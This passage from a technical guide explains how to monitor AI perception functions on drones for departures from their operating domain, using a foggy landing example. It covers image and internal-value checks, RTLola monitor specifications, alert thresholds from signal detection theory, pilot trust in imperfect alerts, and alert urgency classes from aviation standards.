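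On the last DLR flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same as on the other flights, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the other images they compared. A monitor without the edge measure would probably have missed the blur. However, the team tested only one kind of blur on a single flight, and smooth snow or calm water might also produce few edges through a clean lens.

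The same approach works on operating conditions such as altitude and speed. Christensen and colleagues calculate an "affinity" score that is close to 1 near conditions in the recorded data and falls towards 0 away from them. Their formula is *α(x)* = 1 − Π(1 − *αᵢ(x)*), where *αᵢ(x)* is the closeness of the current condition *x* to recorded condition *i*. The system counts as inside the domain while *α(x)* is at or above a threshold. Developers choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude wrongly, then use held-back data to set the threshold to match. Because the score falls gradually, the system can also alert the operator before reaching the boundary.

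Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for two collision-avoidance functions, one vertical and one horizontal, with wrong exclusions limited to 10%. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical function and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the ODD. The 10% limit holds only if conditions in service resemble the data held back. A pilot flying in valid but unrecorded conditions would get alerts that the written ODD does not justify. The method can also fail to alert the pilot to an unsafe condition, because it counts conditions that are common in the data as inside the ODD.

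A developer might instead train a second network to recognise fog. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method because such a detector needs its own training, assurance and ODD. For example, a detector trained on hillside fog might fail in the thin layer that forms over a wet field.

### Checks on the model and its output

A confidence check flags an output when its confidence *c* falls below a threshold *τ*. This check can miss unfamiliar images because, as described earlier, confidence can stay at 98% on an image unlike any in training. Other methods estimate uncertainty separately, for example by running several networks on the same image and flagging it when they disagree.

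A consistency check compares outputs with each other or with what is physically possible. In the landing example, the system could convert each chosen spot to a position *p* on the ground and flag successive images for which |*pₜ* − *pₜ₋₁*| > 1 metre. A good landing spot should not move that far in a tenth of a second. The check would catch a network whose chosen spot keeps moving in the fog, but not one that picks the same obstructed spot every time.

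Monitors can also check the values inside the network. Dario and colleagues collected these values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and stored the range of each group as a "box". The monitor then treats a new detection as suspect if its values fall outside every box. Many researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, but Dario and colleagues classify it as a check on the model. An odd internal value may mean that the image is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish between the two. For the pilot, only an unusual image would be a departure from the domain.

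### The monitors compared on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested the approach-path check, an image check based on DLR's four properties, and the box check on the same runway network. They trained the network on computer-generated images and tested it on 2,212 others, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training images. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The table gives shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the error rate among the images the monitor let through.

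| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach-path limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values (box check) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of wrong images that got through fell by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5%. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but warn that they reject too many correct images for safety-critical use. The last column shows that the three monitors together rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut the share of wrong images that got through to about 12%, so the monitors did only slightly better than random rejection.

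The runway network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the approach-path limits and 20% of those inside, a far smaller difference than in the DLR flights. The DLR drone may have flown further beyond its limits, or crossing the approach limits may have less effect on the runway network's accuracy. Developers therefore cannot assume that crossing a written limit makes errors much more likely, and they need to measure the difference for their own function.

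When the aircraft is outside its approach limits, an alert that reports this is true even if the network finds the runway. The correct images that the monitors rejected should therefore not all be counted as false alerts. A true alert may still be a nuisance alert, which affects pilots differently from a false one.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with artificial fog, noise, brightness and two kinds of blur, at three strengths each. The image check rejected 40% of the images in the lightest fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in the heaviest. The box check rejected only 17% in the heaviest fog. The network was still right on 71% of the images in the heaviest fog, so most of the outputs the image check rejected at that strength were correct. The image check also failed to respond to medium "frosted" blur. It rejected 19% of those images, the same share as without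 any blur, even though the network's error rate nearly doubled to 39%.

For the multicopter, these results favour checking the image itself, since the fog showed up much more clearly there than inside the network. They do not show how quickly a monitor would detect real fog, because the fog was artificial and the researchers judged each image separately, whereas the multicopter's monitor can combine ten images every second.

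### From a written limit to a running monitor

A phrase such as "daylight without fog" has to become a calculation before software can check it. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter, DLR and a German research centre did this with RTLola, a language for writing monitors. DLR also used RTLola for the height, speed and camera limits in its flight tests. In an RTLola specification, input streams carry sensor readings, output streams calculate new values from them, and triggers send the operator a message when a condition becomes true. One example averages altitude over the past 60 seconds, updates the average once a second and triggers if it exceeds 300.

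For the landing function, the input could be the contrast of each image on a scale from 0 to 1. The output could be the average contrast over the past second, updated ten times a second, with a trigger when it falls below 0.20.

A specification also needs a separate trigger for missing data. In the altitude example, the average defaults to zero if no readings arrive, so the trigger stays off. A real monitor with this default would miss an aircraft above the limit whenever the altitude sensor stopped sending data. With a lower limit, such as the one for contrast, the same default would set off a low-contrast alert when the camera failed, and the pilot would look for fog instead of a camera fault.

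Baumeister and colleagues tested their monitors first on recorded flight logs, then with a simulated aircraft, then on the actual onboard hardware and finally in flight, although not every monitor reached the flight tests. They kept the specification the same and changed only the software that connects it to each environment. If the specification had changed, the results from the logs would not apply to the monitor in the aircraft. Most timing problems cannot appear until the simulation stage, because a log file does not reproduce late or out-of-order data.

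Such tests can show that the monitor applies the written rule correctly, but not that 0.20 is the right limit. They also do not protect the monitor from faults it shares with the AI function. In DLR's flights, the image monitor used the same camera and computer as the network, and the tests by Torens and colleagues did not cover the independent hardware that certification may require. If the shared computer stops, the system may produce neither a landing spot nor an alert, so the remote pilot station should treat a loss of data from the monitor as a fault.

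### False triggers, persistence and hysteresis

A monitor that rarely errs on one image can err often over a whole flight. During the multicopter's 30-second descent from 60 metres to the ground, its camera takes 300 images. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of images in clear air. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger per descent is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

At 1% per image, it would be 95%. Alerting on single images is therefore impractical unless the error rate is extremely low.

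The usual remedy for false alerts is persistence, which requires the condition to last for some time before the alert appears. If the monitor has to flag every image for one second, a false alert needs ten wrong results in a row. This would practically never happen if the errors were independent, but successive images show almost the same scene, so a wet roof that causes a wrong result in one image will probably cause the same error in the next nine.

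The false alert rate still has an upper limit, however strong the correlation. An error rate of 0.1% per image means an average of 0.3 wrongly flagged images per descent. Each false alert requires at least ten, so at most 3% of descents can have one. This limit assumes that the error rate from testing holds in service, where new surfaces or unusual light could raise it. The rest of the example therefore assumes that 5% of clear-air descents produce a false alert, which corresponds to an error rate of at least 0.17% per image.

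Requiring ten flagged images in a row delays the alert. The drone enters the fog at 40 metres, so the alert comes at 38 metres at the earliest, if the monitor flags every image from the start. A condition that begins below 12 metres cannot trigger the alert before the drone commits to a landing spot at 10 metres. A strict rule also restarts the count after a single unflagged image. If the monitor flags 90% of foggy images independently, the average wait for ten in a row is 1.9 seconds. If it flags only 40%, as the image check did in the lightest artificial fog, the average wait is about 26 minutes. Correlation between successive images would shorten these waits, but thin fog could still go unreported for the whole descent.

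Looser rules reduce this problem. The monitor could require eight of the last ten images to be flagged. At a 90% detection rate, this condition is met 93% of the time once the drone has been in fog for a second. The monitor could also average the contrast itself, as in the specification above, so that ten images slightly below the limit count for more than one image far below it. DLR's design leaves part of this judgement to the pilot. A warning light comes on when the monitor rejects images, and counters show how many it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot in these tests. A pilot with 15 seconds to act has little use for a 30-second count, so the landing function needs software to apply its persistence rule.

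Hysteresis keeps an alert from flickering on and off in patchy fog by using one limit to start the alert and another to end it. The landing monitor might start the alert when average contrast falls below 0.20 and end it only after contrast has stayed above 0.25 for three seconds. Torens and colleagues also ask whether the AI function may resume after conditions recover or must stay off after one departure from its domain. Keeping it off is simpler for the pilot to follow, but a drone that often meets thin fog would then often lose the function.

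### What each check allows the alert to say

An alert can only report what the monitor has detected. If a sensor measures light below the system's limit, the alert can read "light below limit", and the pilot will understand the problem and may be able to fly somewhere brighter. An alert that reads "input unlike training data" does not identify the cause, so the pilot cannot tell from it whether to climb, wait or clean the lens.

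| Result of the check | What the alert can truthfully say | What it cannot say without more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measured height, speed or light is outside a limit | Which limit the drone has crossed and by how much | That the AI function's output is wrong |
| One image property is outside its limit | "Image contrast low" | Whether the reason is fog, a dirty lens or a featureless surface |
| The combined distance score is too high | "Camera image unlike training data" | Which property or condition is responsible |
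| Confidence is low or internal values are unusual | "Landing spot uncertain" | That the drone has left its domain |
| The chosen landing spot keeps moving | "Landing spot unstable" | Why, or that a stable spot would be safe |

In the fog example, the contrast check supports only the message "image contrast low". The system needs a second source to identify fog, such as a visibility sensor or a laser scanner that picks up reflections from the droplets. Without one, it can report at most "possible fog", and the instruction to stop the descent must also be appropriate if the cause is a dirty lens.

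## False alerts, missed alerts and where to set the threshold

In the fog example, the monitor alerts the pilot when average image contrast falls below 0.20. A higher limit would miss less fog, because the monitor would also detect thinner fog, but it would cause more false alerts over wet roofs and dark lawns. The best limit depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and on how pilots respond to the alert once they have learned how often it is wrong.

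### Four outcomes and one threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine separates a signal from background noise when the two can look alike. It sorts alert decisions into four outcomes:

| | Drone outside the domain | Drone inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alert |
| **No alert** | Missed alert | Correct rejection |

Suppose the monitor records the lowest one-second average contrast in each descent. These values form a bell curve centred on 0.25 in clear air and another centred on 0.15 in fog, each with a standard deviation of 0.0304. With a threshold of 0.20, the monitor detects 95% of foggy descents and gives a false alert in 5% of clear ones. Because the curves overlap, every threshold produces some errors.

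The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the monitor's sensitivity, or *d′*. Here it is 0.10/0.0304, or about 3.3. Moving the threshold does not change *d′*. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.18 cuts false alerts from 5% to about 1% of clear descents, but it also cuts detection from 95% to 84%. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs to improve the measurement, perhaps by adding a visibility sensor.

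### The probability that an alert is true

Suppose that 1% of descents meet fog. In 10,000 descents, the monitor detects 95 of the 100 foggy ones and gives false alerts in 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 alerts are true, or about 16%. In general, if *p* is the share of descents outside the domain, *H* the share of those that the monitor detects, and *F* the share of the remaining descents with a false alert, then

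P(outside the domain, given an alert) = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Cutting *F* to 0.5% raises the result to about 66% if detection stays at 95%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.172 would cut *F* that far, but the monitor would then detect only 76% of foggy descents. Keeping detection at 95% with an *F* of 0.5% would require a *d′* of about 4.2.

| Contrast threshold | False alerts in clear descents | Foggy descents detected | Alerts that are true |
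|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 16% | 99% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| 0.18 | 1.1% | 84% | 44% |
| 0.17 | 0.4% | 74% | 64% |

The share of true alerts also depends on where the drone flies. At a site where 10% of descents meet fog, 68% of the same monitor's alerts would be true at the threshold of 0.20. A pilot who learned to trust the monitor there would trust it too much at a site with less fog.

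The absence of an alert is far more reliable than an alert. When 1% of descents are foggy, only 5 of the 9,410 descents without an alert are foggy, so the absence of an alert is correct 99.95% of the time.

### False alerts and nuisance alerts

An alert is false if the condition it reports is absent. A nuisance alert is unnecessary in the situation, although the system is working as designed. EASA's guidance on airliner alerts, AMC 25.1322, defines false alerts more narrowly, as those caused by a failure in the alerting system or its sensors.

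The narrower definition poorly fits the errors of a statistical monitor. Over a wet roof in clear air, the camera works, the software calculates correctly, and contrast is below 0.20. Nothing has failed, so the alert would count as a nuisance under AMC 25.1322, even if its message reads "fog" and is therefore untrue. A manufacturer who counted only alerts caused by equipment failures could report no false alerts for a monitor that is wrong five times out of six.

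It seems better to call an alert false whenever its statement is untrue, whatever the cause. Whether an alert is false then depends on its wording. "Image contrast low" is true over the wet roof, so that alert is at worst a nuisance. Vaguer wording should not count as much of an improvement, though, because the pilot loses the same amount of time either way.

Distinguishing false alerts from unnecessary ones is still useful because the remedies differ. Developers can reduce false alerts with a better measurement, a different threshold or a longer persistence time. If the drone descends through fog to a surveyed pad without using the landing network, an alert that the network is outside its operating domain is true but unnecessary, and developers can suppress it while the network is idle.

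In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, an alert about exceeding the approach limits could be correct even when the network found the runway. Logs should therefore record separately whether the drone was outside its domain and whether the network was wrong.

### Compliance and reliance

Pilots can depend on an alert in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds, and reliance means not checking the monitored condition while the alert is silent. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) takes these terms from a model by Meyer, in which false alerts reduce compliance and missed alerts reduce reliance.

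In one experiment, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched camera images for camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for ten system failures of 30 seconds each. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. Two other groups had alerts that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these groups had three false alerts and one miss, and the other had three misses and one false alert. Workload was high when a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

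| Alerts | Failures detected, high workload | Average response time, high workload | Share of gaze on gauges, low workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 5.7% |
| Mostly false-alert errors | 42% | 23.3 s | 11.3% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 18.6% |

Under high workload, pilots whose alerts were often false did worse than pilots with no alerts. Those with frequent false alerts took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two alerted groups. They then spent about 7 more seconds checking the gauges before they responded. In the fog example, the drone commits to a landing spot 15 seconds after it enters the fog, so a pilot who needed 23 seconds would be too late even if the alert came as soon as the drone entered the fog.

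Pilots whose alerts often missed failures still looked promptly when an alert sounded. But they watched the gauges more than pilots without alerts did, and they found 61% of the camouflaged objects, compared with 89% for pilots without alerts. The difference in objects found was only a marginal trend, and the groups were small.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, reported two similar experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. When reliability was low, false alerts were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance (responding when an alert sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when no alert sounds) are relatively independent.

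In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) disputed this, arguing that the earlier experiments had too few errors and measured the other tasks too coarsely. They gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One aid gave 40 true alerts and 32 false ones, while another missed 32 of the 40 failures, so both were right in 60% of trials. After a true alert, students responded in 1.7 seconds with the aid prone to false alerts and in 0.4 seconds with the aid prone to misses. False alerts also worsened tracking while the aid was silent, which means they reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

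Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts may damage trust in the whole aid because people notice them at once, whereas a miss can go unnoticed.

Later evidence is mixed. A meta-analysis in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) found that people complied more as the share of true alerts rose and relied more as the share of correct silences rose. In Schuler's own experiment, with five groups of 25, participants adjusted to alerts and to silence separately, which is closer to the original claim of independence.

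*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) challenges the view that false alerts do more harm than misses. On a cockpit traffic display, a ratio of four false alerts to one miss improved accuracy and performance on the concurrent task, while systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance. These results may be compatible with those of the student experiment, because the aid prone to false alerts in that experiment was wrong in 80% of trials without a failure. A milder bias towards false alerts may do little harm.

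An unreliable alert may also affect how pilots respond to other alerts. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared to judge the system as a whole instead of judging each aid separately. If pilots do the same in service, an unreliable fog alert could slow their response to a low-battery alert.

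These experiments differ from the fog example in ways that could change the size of the effects. Participants could check a gauge, but a remote pilot may have no independent view of the fog. Dixon and colleagues told students after every trial whether their response was right, while a pilot may never find out whether an alert was true. Even for the aid prone to false alerts, 56% of alerts were true, compared with 16% in the fog example. Pilots might therefore comply with the fog alert even less than the students did with theirs, although the risk of injuring someone might make pilots more cautious.

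*Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) describes a test platform for studying how disturbances in a drone's motion affect a supervisor's decision to intervene. This is relevant to reliance because a pilot who sees an unsteady picture may act without waiting for an alert, but these disturbances are different from false or missed alerts.

### How reliable the alert has to be

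In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people perform worse with automation than without it when the automation is correct less than about 70% of the time. They used 16 studies in which participants could see the raw data and knew that the automation could err. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues analysed 12 studies more rigorously for the FAA and estimated the figure at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

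Neither figure works as a requirement for the out-of-domain alert. At a threshold of 0.20, the fog monitor is correct in 95% of descents, yet most of its alerts are false. A monitor that never gave an alert would be correct in 99% of descents. When the condition is rare, most correct results come from descents that needed no alert and got none.

Rein and colleagues had the same problem with Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65% mark when they counted a large set of cases in which it was right not to alert, and failed when they counted none. Their data were also too noisy to show whether the share of true alerts affected human performance. Schuler's analysis links that share to compliance, so a designer can still specify it, but has to find the acceptable value by testing.

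### Showing likelihood, showing confidence and naming the cause

**Graded alerts** show the pilot how likely the condition is. The monitor could report "fog likely" below 0.18 and "fog possible" between 0.18 and 0.20. In 10,000 descents, this would divide the 590 alerts into 189 strong ones, of which 44% are true, and 401 weak ones, of which 3% are true. Pilots would have better reason to respond to strong alerts at once. But 11 of the 95 true alerts would be weak ones, which pilots might learn to ignore. Pilots would also have to interpret the grade, and weak alerts would still interrupt them.

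Little evidence supports this remedy. The cockpit traffic study left the benefit of likelihood alerts to further research. In Schuler's test of a related idea, participants who were told beforehand how often the automation was right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience. Training could give remote pilots the same information without taking their attention in flight, as long as the figure matches the automation's accuracy where they fly.

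**A continuous confidence display** would let the pilot watch the system approach its limit and perhaps act before any alert, but pilots may not use it well. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made poor use of an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a *d′* of 3, close to the fog monitor's 3.3, yet participants performed near the level of the least efficient models that the researchers compared, and well below pairs of people working together.

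A confidence figure also has to be calibrated, so that outputs with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), calibration data should match the conditions in service as closely as possible. Outside the domain, the data probably will not match those conditions, so the confidence figure is least dependable when the pilot needs it most. A display of measured contrast, with the limit marked on the scale, would be less misleading. However, either display takes attention, and an alert is supposed to free pilots from watching a gauge.

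If an alert names its cause, the pilot knows where to look. After "image contrast low", the pilot may be able to tell a wet roof from fog by glancing at the camera picture. People do use such checks when they can. Students whose aid was prone to false alerts followed only 35% of them, and Schuler found that people check more often when automation performs worse.

But checking takes time, judging by the roughly 7 seconds in the simulated-drone experiment. A specific message might shorten the check, though none of these experiments tested that. The pilot can also get the check wrong, for instance by mistaking an even grey patch for a lawn and dismissing a true alert. For the multicopter, the pilot should stop the descent first and then check the cause, because hovering briefly does little harm if the alert was false. Naming the cause appears to be the most useful of the three remedies, provided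 the pilot's first action does not depend on the check.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Let *C*ₘ be the cost of a missed alert and *C*f the cost of a false one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of a descent is

*p*(1 − *H*)*C*ₘ + (1 − *p*)*F* *C*f.

This is lowest if the monitor alerts whenever the fog curve, at the measured contrast, is more than ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*C*f/*C*ₘ) times as high as the clear-air curve. The two curves cross at a contrast of 0.20, so with 1% fog, 0.20 is the best threshold if a missed alert is 99 times as bad as a false one. The best threshold is about 0.22 if a missed alert is 1,000 times as bad, and about 0.18 if it is ten times as bad.

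*C*ₘ equals the probability of a bad landing multiplied by the harm it would do. This is less than the full harm of an accident, because the network may choose a good spot even in fog. *C*f includes delay, battery charge, the pilot's attention, and any risk from the unnecessary manoeuvre. It arises mostly in ordinary conditions, where the image check used by Dario and colleagues wrongly rejected 15% of all images. They reasonably accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare, but that reason does not apply to ordinary conditions.

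The formula above also assumes that pilots act on every true alert. If they act in time on only a share *R* of them, the first term becomes *p*(1 − *HR*)*C*ₘ, and the experiments suggest that *R* falls as false alerts increase. Suppose pilots act in time on 40% of true alerts at a threshold of 0.22 and on 80% at 0.18. They then respond in time in 40% of foggy descents at 0.22 and 67% at 0.18, even though the monitor is more sensitive at 0.22 and detects more fog. These values of *R* are invented, and a designer would have to measure *R* with pilots under realistic workload.

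The National Academies say the aim is a setting that detects essentially all departures at an acceptable false alert rate. The fog monitor may have no such setting. Detecting 99% of foggy descents with false alerts in 0.5% of clear ones would require a *d′* of about 4.9. If it has none, the developer would have to improve the sensors, narrow the conditions for flight or reduce the harm from a miss. The National Academies also warn that estimated error rates hold only if the test data represent the conditions outside the domain, and suggest that independent teams collect that data.

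With an automatic fallback, the drone stops its own descent when the monitor triggers, so a slow or sceptical pilot no longer leads directly to a bad landing and *R* matters much less. A false trigger causes a pause and uses some battery charge, so the designer can set a more sensitive threshold for the fallback than for the alert that interrupts the pilot. At a threshold of 0.22, the drone would pause unnecessarily in about 1,600 of 10,000 descents, which may be too many for a small battery. While the drone hovers, the monitor can collect more images before alerting the pilot, although a wet roof will look the same in all of them. The fallback gives no protection when the monitor misses the fog, because the same trigger starts both the pause and the alert.

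## Deciding how urgent the alert is

An alert can interrupt the pilot at once or wait on the display until the pilot next looks. Under airliner rules, the choice depends on how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must act on it. EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* includes the full text of CS 25.1322 and its guidance, AMC 25.1322. CS 25.1322 defines three classes of alert.

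| Class | Crew awareness | Crew response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate |
| Caution | Immediate | Subsequent |
| Advisory | Required, but not immediately | May be required subsequently |

FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) contains the same hierarchy. Both texts cover airliners, but *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems* (Williams, Mofle and Choi, 2021) reports that the definitions are expected to apply to drone control stations too.

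The guidance also covers conditions above and below these classes. Some conditions, such as ground proximity, leave the crew too little time to see a general warning light and then look for the reason, so each has its own message or sound. A condition that the crew need not know about should not cause an alert, though the system may still show a status message that does not interfere with the alerts.

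### Why the response determines the class

The definitions do not mention the technology behind an alert, so an out-of-domain alert has no class of its own. Similarly, under EASA's guidance, the failure of one sensor among several may need no alert, but the failure of the only sensor should produce one.

A joint policy by EASA, the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities applies the definitions to a case similar to the fog example, in which an airliner loses its guidance during an instrument approach. This could happen because a ground transmitter has failed while everything on board still works. The authorities agreed that the pilots must know at once, but they did not mandate a warning. The right response depends on altitude, weather and the exact fault, and the alerting system cannot determine all of these. A warning would also only distract pilots who can see the runway.

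The same reasoning supports a warning for the multicopter. Its pilot has no view of the ground to fall back on, and the system tracks the drone's height and whether the network is selecting the landing spot. Above 10 metres, stopping the descent is the right response whether the cause is fog or a dirty lens. The policy also cites a European rule for landings in very low visibility. Under that rule, if a malfunction requires the crew to abandon the landing, the system must announce it clearly enough for them to act without further interpretation.

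Even specialists can find the definitions difficult to apply. The European and US texts have been harmonised since 2011, but the authorities interpreted them differently, and a first group of experts failed to agree. EASA's guidance recommends discussing early in a project which conditions need alerts, which seems especially sensible for a new kind of alert.

### A procedure for out-of-domain alerts

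For an AI function outside its domain, a designer can work through five questions:

1. What is the function controlling now, or about to control? If nothing uses its output, the pilot has nothing to correct yet.
2. What harm could a wrong output do in this phase of flight? A function that frames photographs may go wrong within a second, but a bad photograph does not justify a warning.
3. How much time remains in which someone could still prevent the harm? Call this *T*.
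4. Does another source of information or an automatic fallback cover the function, and is it working?
5. Must the pilot act, and if so, how long will the pilot, the C2 link and the aircraft take between them? Call this *R*.

CS 25.1322 sets no limits in seconds. One workable approach is to compare the spare time, *T* − *R*, with what else the pilot might do first. The alert is a warning if there is no time for another task. It is a caution if there is time to finish another task but not to wait for the pilot's next routine look at the display. If the pilot can safely learn of the departure at that next look, an advisory is enough. If the pilot doesn't need to know at all, the system only records the departure.

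In the fog example, the alert appears at 38 metres at the earliest, 14 seconds before the drone commits to a landing spot. If *R* is 9 seconds, the pilot has 5 seconds to spare. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots checked their gauges for about 7 seconds. A pilot who spent that long checking the camera picture first would act too late, so the alert has to be a warning.

If the fog began at 20 metres, the pilot would have only 4 seconds to respond to the alert, which is too little time. A more urgent alert would not help, so the drone would have to stop by itself or not begin the descent when fog is likely.

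An automatic fallback can lower the alert's class because it changes what the pilot has to do. EASA's *Concept Paper* describes one in which a monitor takes the AI system out of use and a conventional backup, which may have to be independent of the AI constituent, takes over. If the multicopter stops its own descent, its pilot needs to know immediately but can take some time to decide what to do next, so a caution is enough. The system should confirm that the descent has stopped before it issues a caution instead of a warning. If the multicopter keeps descending, the pilot needs a warning and now has less time to respond.

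The procedure classifies an alert without regard to how likely it is to be true. With the contrast threshold at 0.20, about five in six fog alerts are false. Downgrading the warning to a caution would not solve this problem, because the pilot still has to act at once when the fog is real. The developer needs a better monitor or an automatic fallback.

### The procedure applied

The cases below are invented. In the cruise case, the drone is ten minutes from its landing site, and a weather report shows fog there too.

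| Situation | What the output affects | Possible harm, and when | Other cover | What the pilot must do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in the final descent, above 10 metres | Choice of landing spot | Injury on the ground; 15 seconds from entering the fog to commitment | None | Stop the descent now | Warning |
| Same descent, but the drone stops itself | Nothing while it hovers | None until the battery runs low | Automatic stop, confirmed | Decide whether to wait, climb or divert | Caution |
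| Same fog in cruise, landing function unused | Nothing yet | Bad landing in ten minutes | Time to choose another site | Perhaps change the destination | Advisory |
| Traffic detector outside its light limits | Avoidance of other aircraft | Collision; time unknown | Receiver for aircraft that broadcast their position | Know now, then leave the area or land | Caution |
| Route adviser outside its data range because of strong wind | The pilot's choice of route | Low battery, after several minutes | The pilot's own planning | Perhaps check or reject the route | Advisory |
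| Camera navigation over open water, satellite positioning working | Nothing, as it is only a backup | None unless satellite positioning fails | Satellite positioning | Know that the backup is unavailable | Advisory |
| Camera navigation over open water, satellite positioning lost | The drone's estimated position | Drift towards an obstacle; depends on distance | None | Stop relying on the position | Warning near obstacles, otherwise caution |

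The traffic detector is the hardest case to classify. An undetected aircraft could already be close, so the pilot must know at once. But the pilot cannot tell which way to turn without knowing where the other aircraft is, and an immediate manoeuvre might make matters worse. A caution fits for the same reason it fits the loss of guidance on an airliner. The receiver provides only partial cover. PX4's *detect and avoid*, documentation for an open-source drone autopilot, notes that the autopilot's staged traffic alerts handle only cooperative traffic, which excludes aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

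The route adviser's class could also change. If the drone is already flying a route the adviser proposed and the wind is using up the battery reserve, the pilot needs at least a caution.

The fog monitor may report the same contrast, say 0.15, in cruise and in the final descent. The alert is an advisory in cruise but a warning in the final descent, because by then the network has started to choose a landing spot and *T* has shrunk from ten minutes to seconds. Under EASA's guidance, designers may need to move an alert to a higher class in some phases of flight, and should state what information the change depends on. For the multicopter, that information would include its height, whether the landing function is in use and whether the automatic stop is available.

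Software that alerts only when contrast crosses the limit would give no warning if the drone were already in fog when the landing function took over, because contrast would start below the limit and stay there during the descent. The software therefore has to check the current state whenever the phase changes. Better still, it could prevent the descent from starting while contrast is below the limit.

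### How drone traffic alerts divide urgency

Detect-and-avoid systems, which help remote pilots keep clear of other aircraft, already use graded alerts. RTCA, a US standards organisation, specifies these alerts in DO-365. The structure below comes from revision B, as Williams and colleagues describe it; GlobalSpec lists a later revision, C. Under this standard, aircraft are "well clear" if they stay roughly 0.75 nautical miles apart horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with an added allowance for closing speed.

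| Traffic alert | Condition | Class | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory traffic | Other aircraft nearby, more than 700 feet above or below | Advisory | Be aware of it |
| Preventive | Other aircraft will pass 450 to 700 feet above or below | Caution | Keep altitude and watch for a change |
| Corrective | Loss of well clear predicted, with about 55 seconds' notice | Caution | Choose a manoeuvre and contact air traffic control, then manoeuvre |
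| Warning | Loss of well clear predicted within 25 seconds | Warning | Manoeuvre, then contact air traffic control |

The corrective alert and the warning both call for a manoeuvre, but they differ in whether the pilot has time to talk to air traffic control first. NASA has tested whether marking that difference helps. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018) divided 15 pilots into three groups. The results for severe encounters, which began 15 or 25 seconds before the loss of well clear, were as follows.

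| Alerts available | Contacted air traffic control before manoeuvring | Lost well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Cautions only | 76% | 47.1% |
| Cautions and a spoken warning | 42% | 40.8% |
| Cautions, a spoken warning and a red symbol | 12% | 15.5% |

In less severe encounters, all the groups saw the same cautions and performed about the same. This suggests that the warning helped mainly by showing pilots which task came first. In the cautions-only group, 39 of the 43 losses of well clear happened after pilots called air traffic control when there was no time to do so. The groups were small, though, and most of the ineffective manoeuvres in the middle group came from two pilots who each had one poor run.

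An earlier NASA design used a single caution from about 70 seconds before the loss of well clear until the loss occurred. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, compared it with a later design that added a warning at 25 seconds. With the single caution, pilots seemed to manoeuvre early instead of assuming they had time to coordinate, but they reacted less urgently than pilots who received the new warning. The displays also differed substantially between the two simulations, so the warning may not account for the whole difference.

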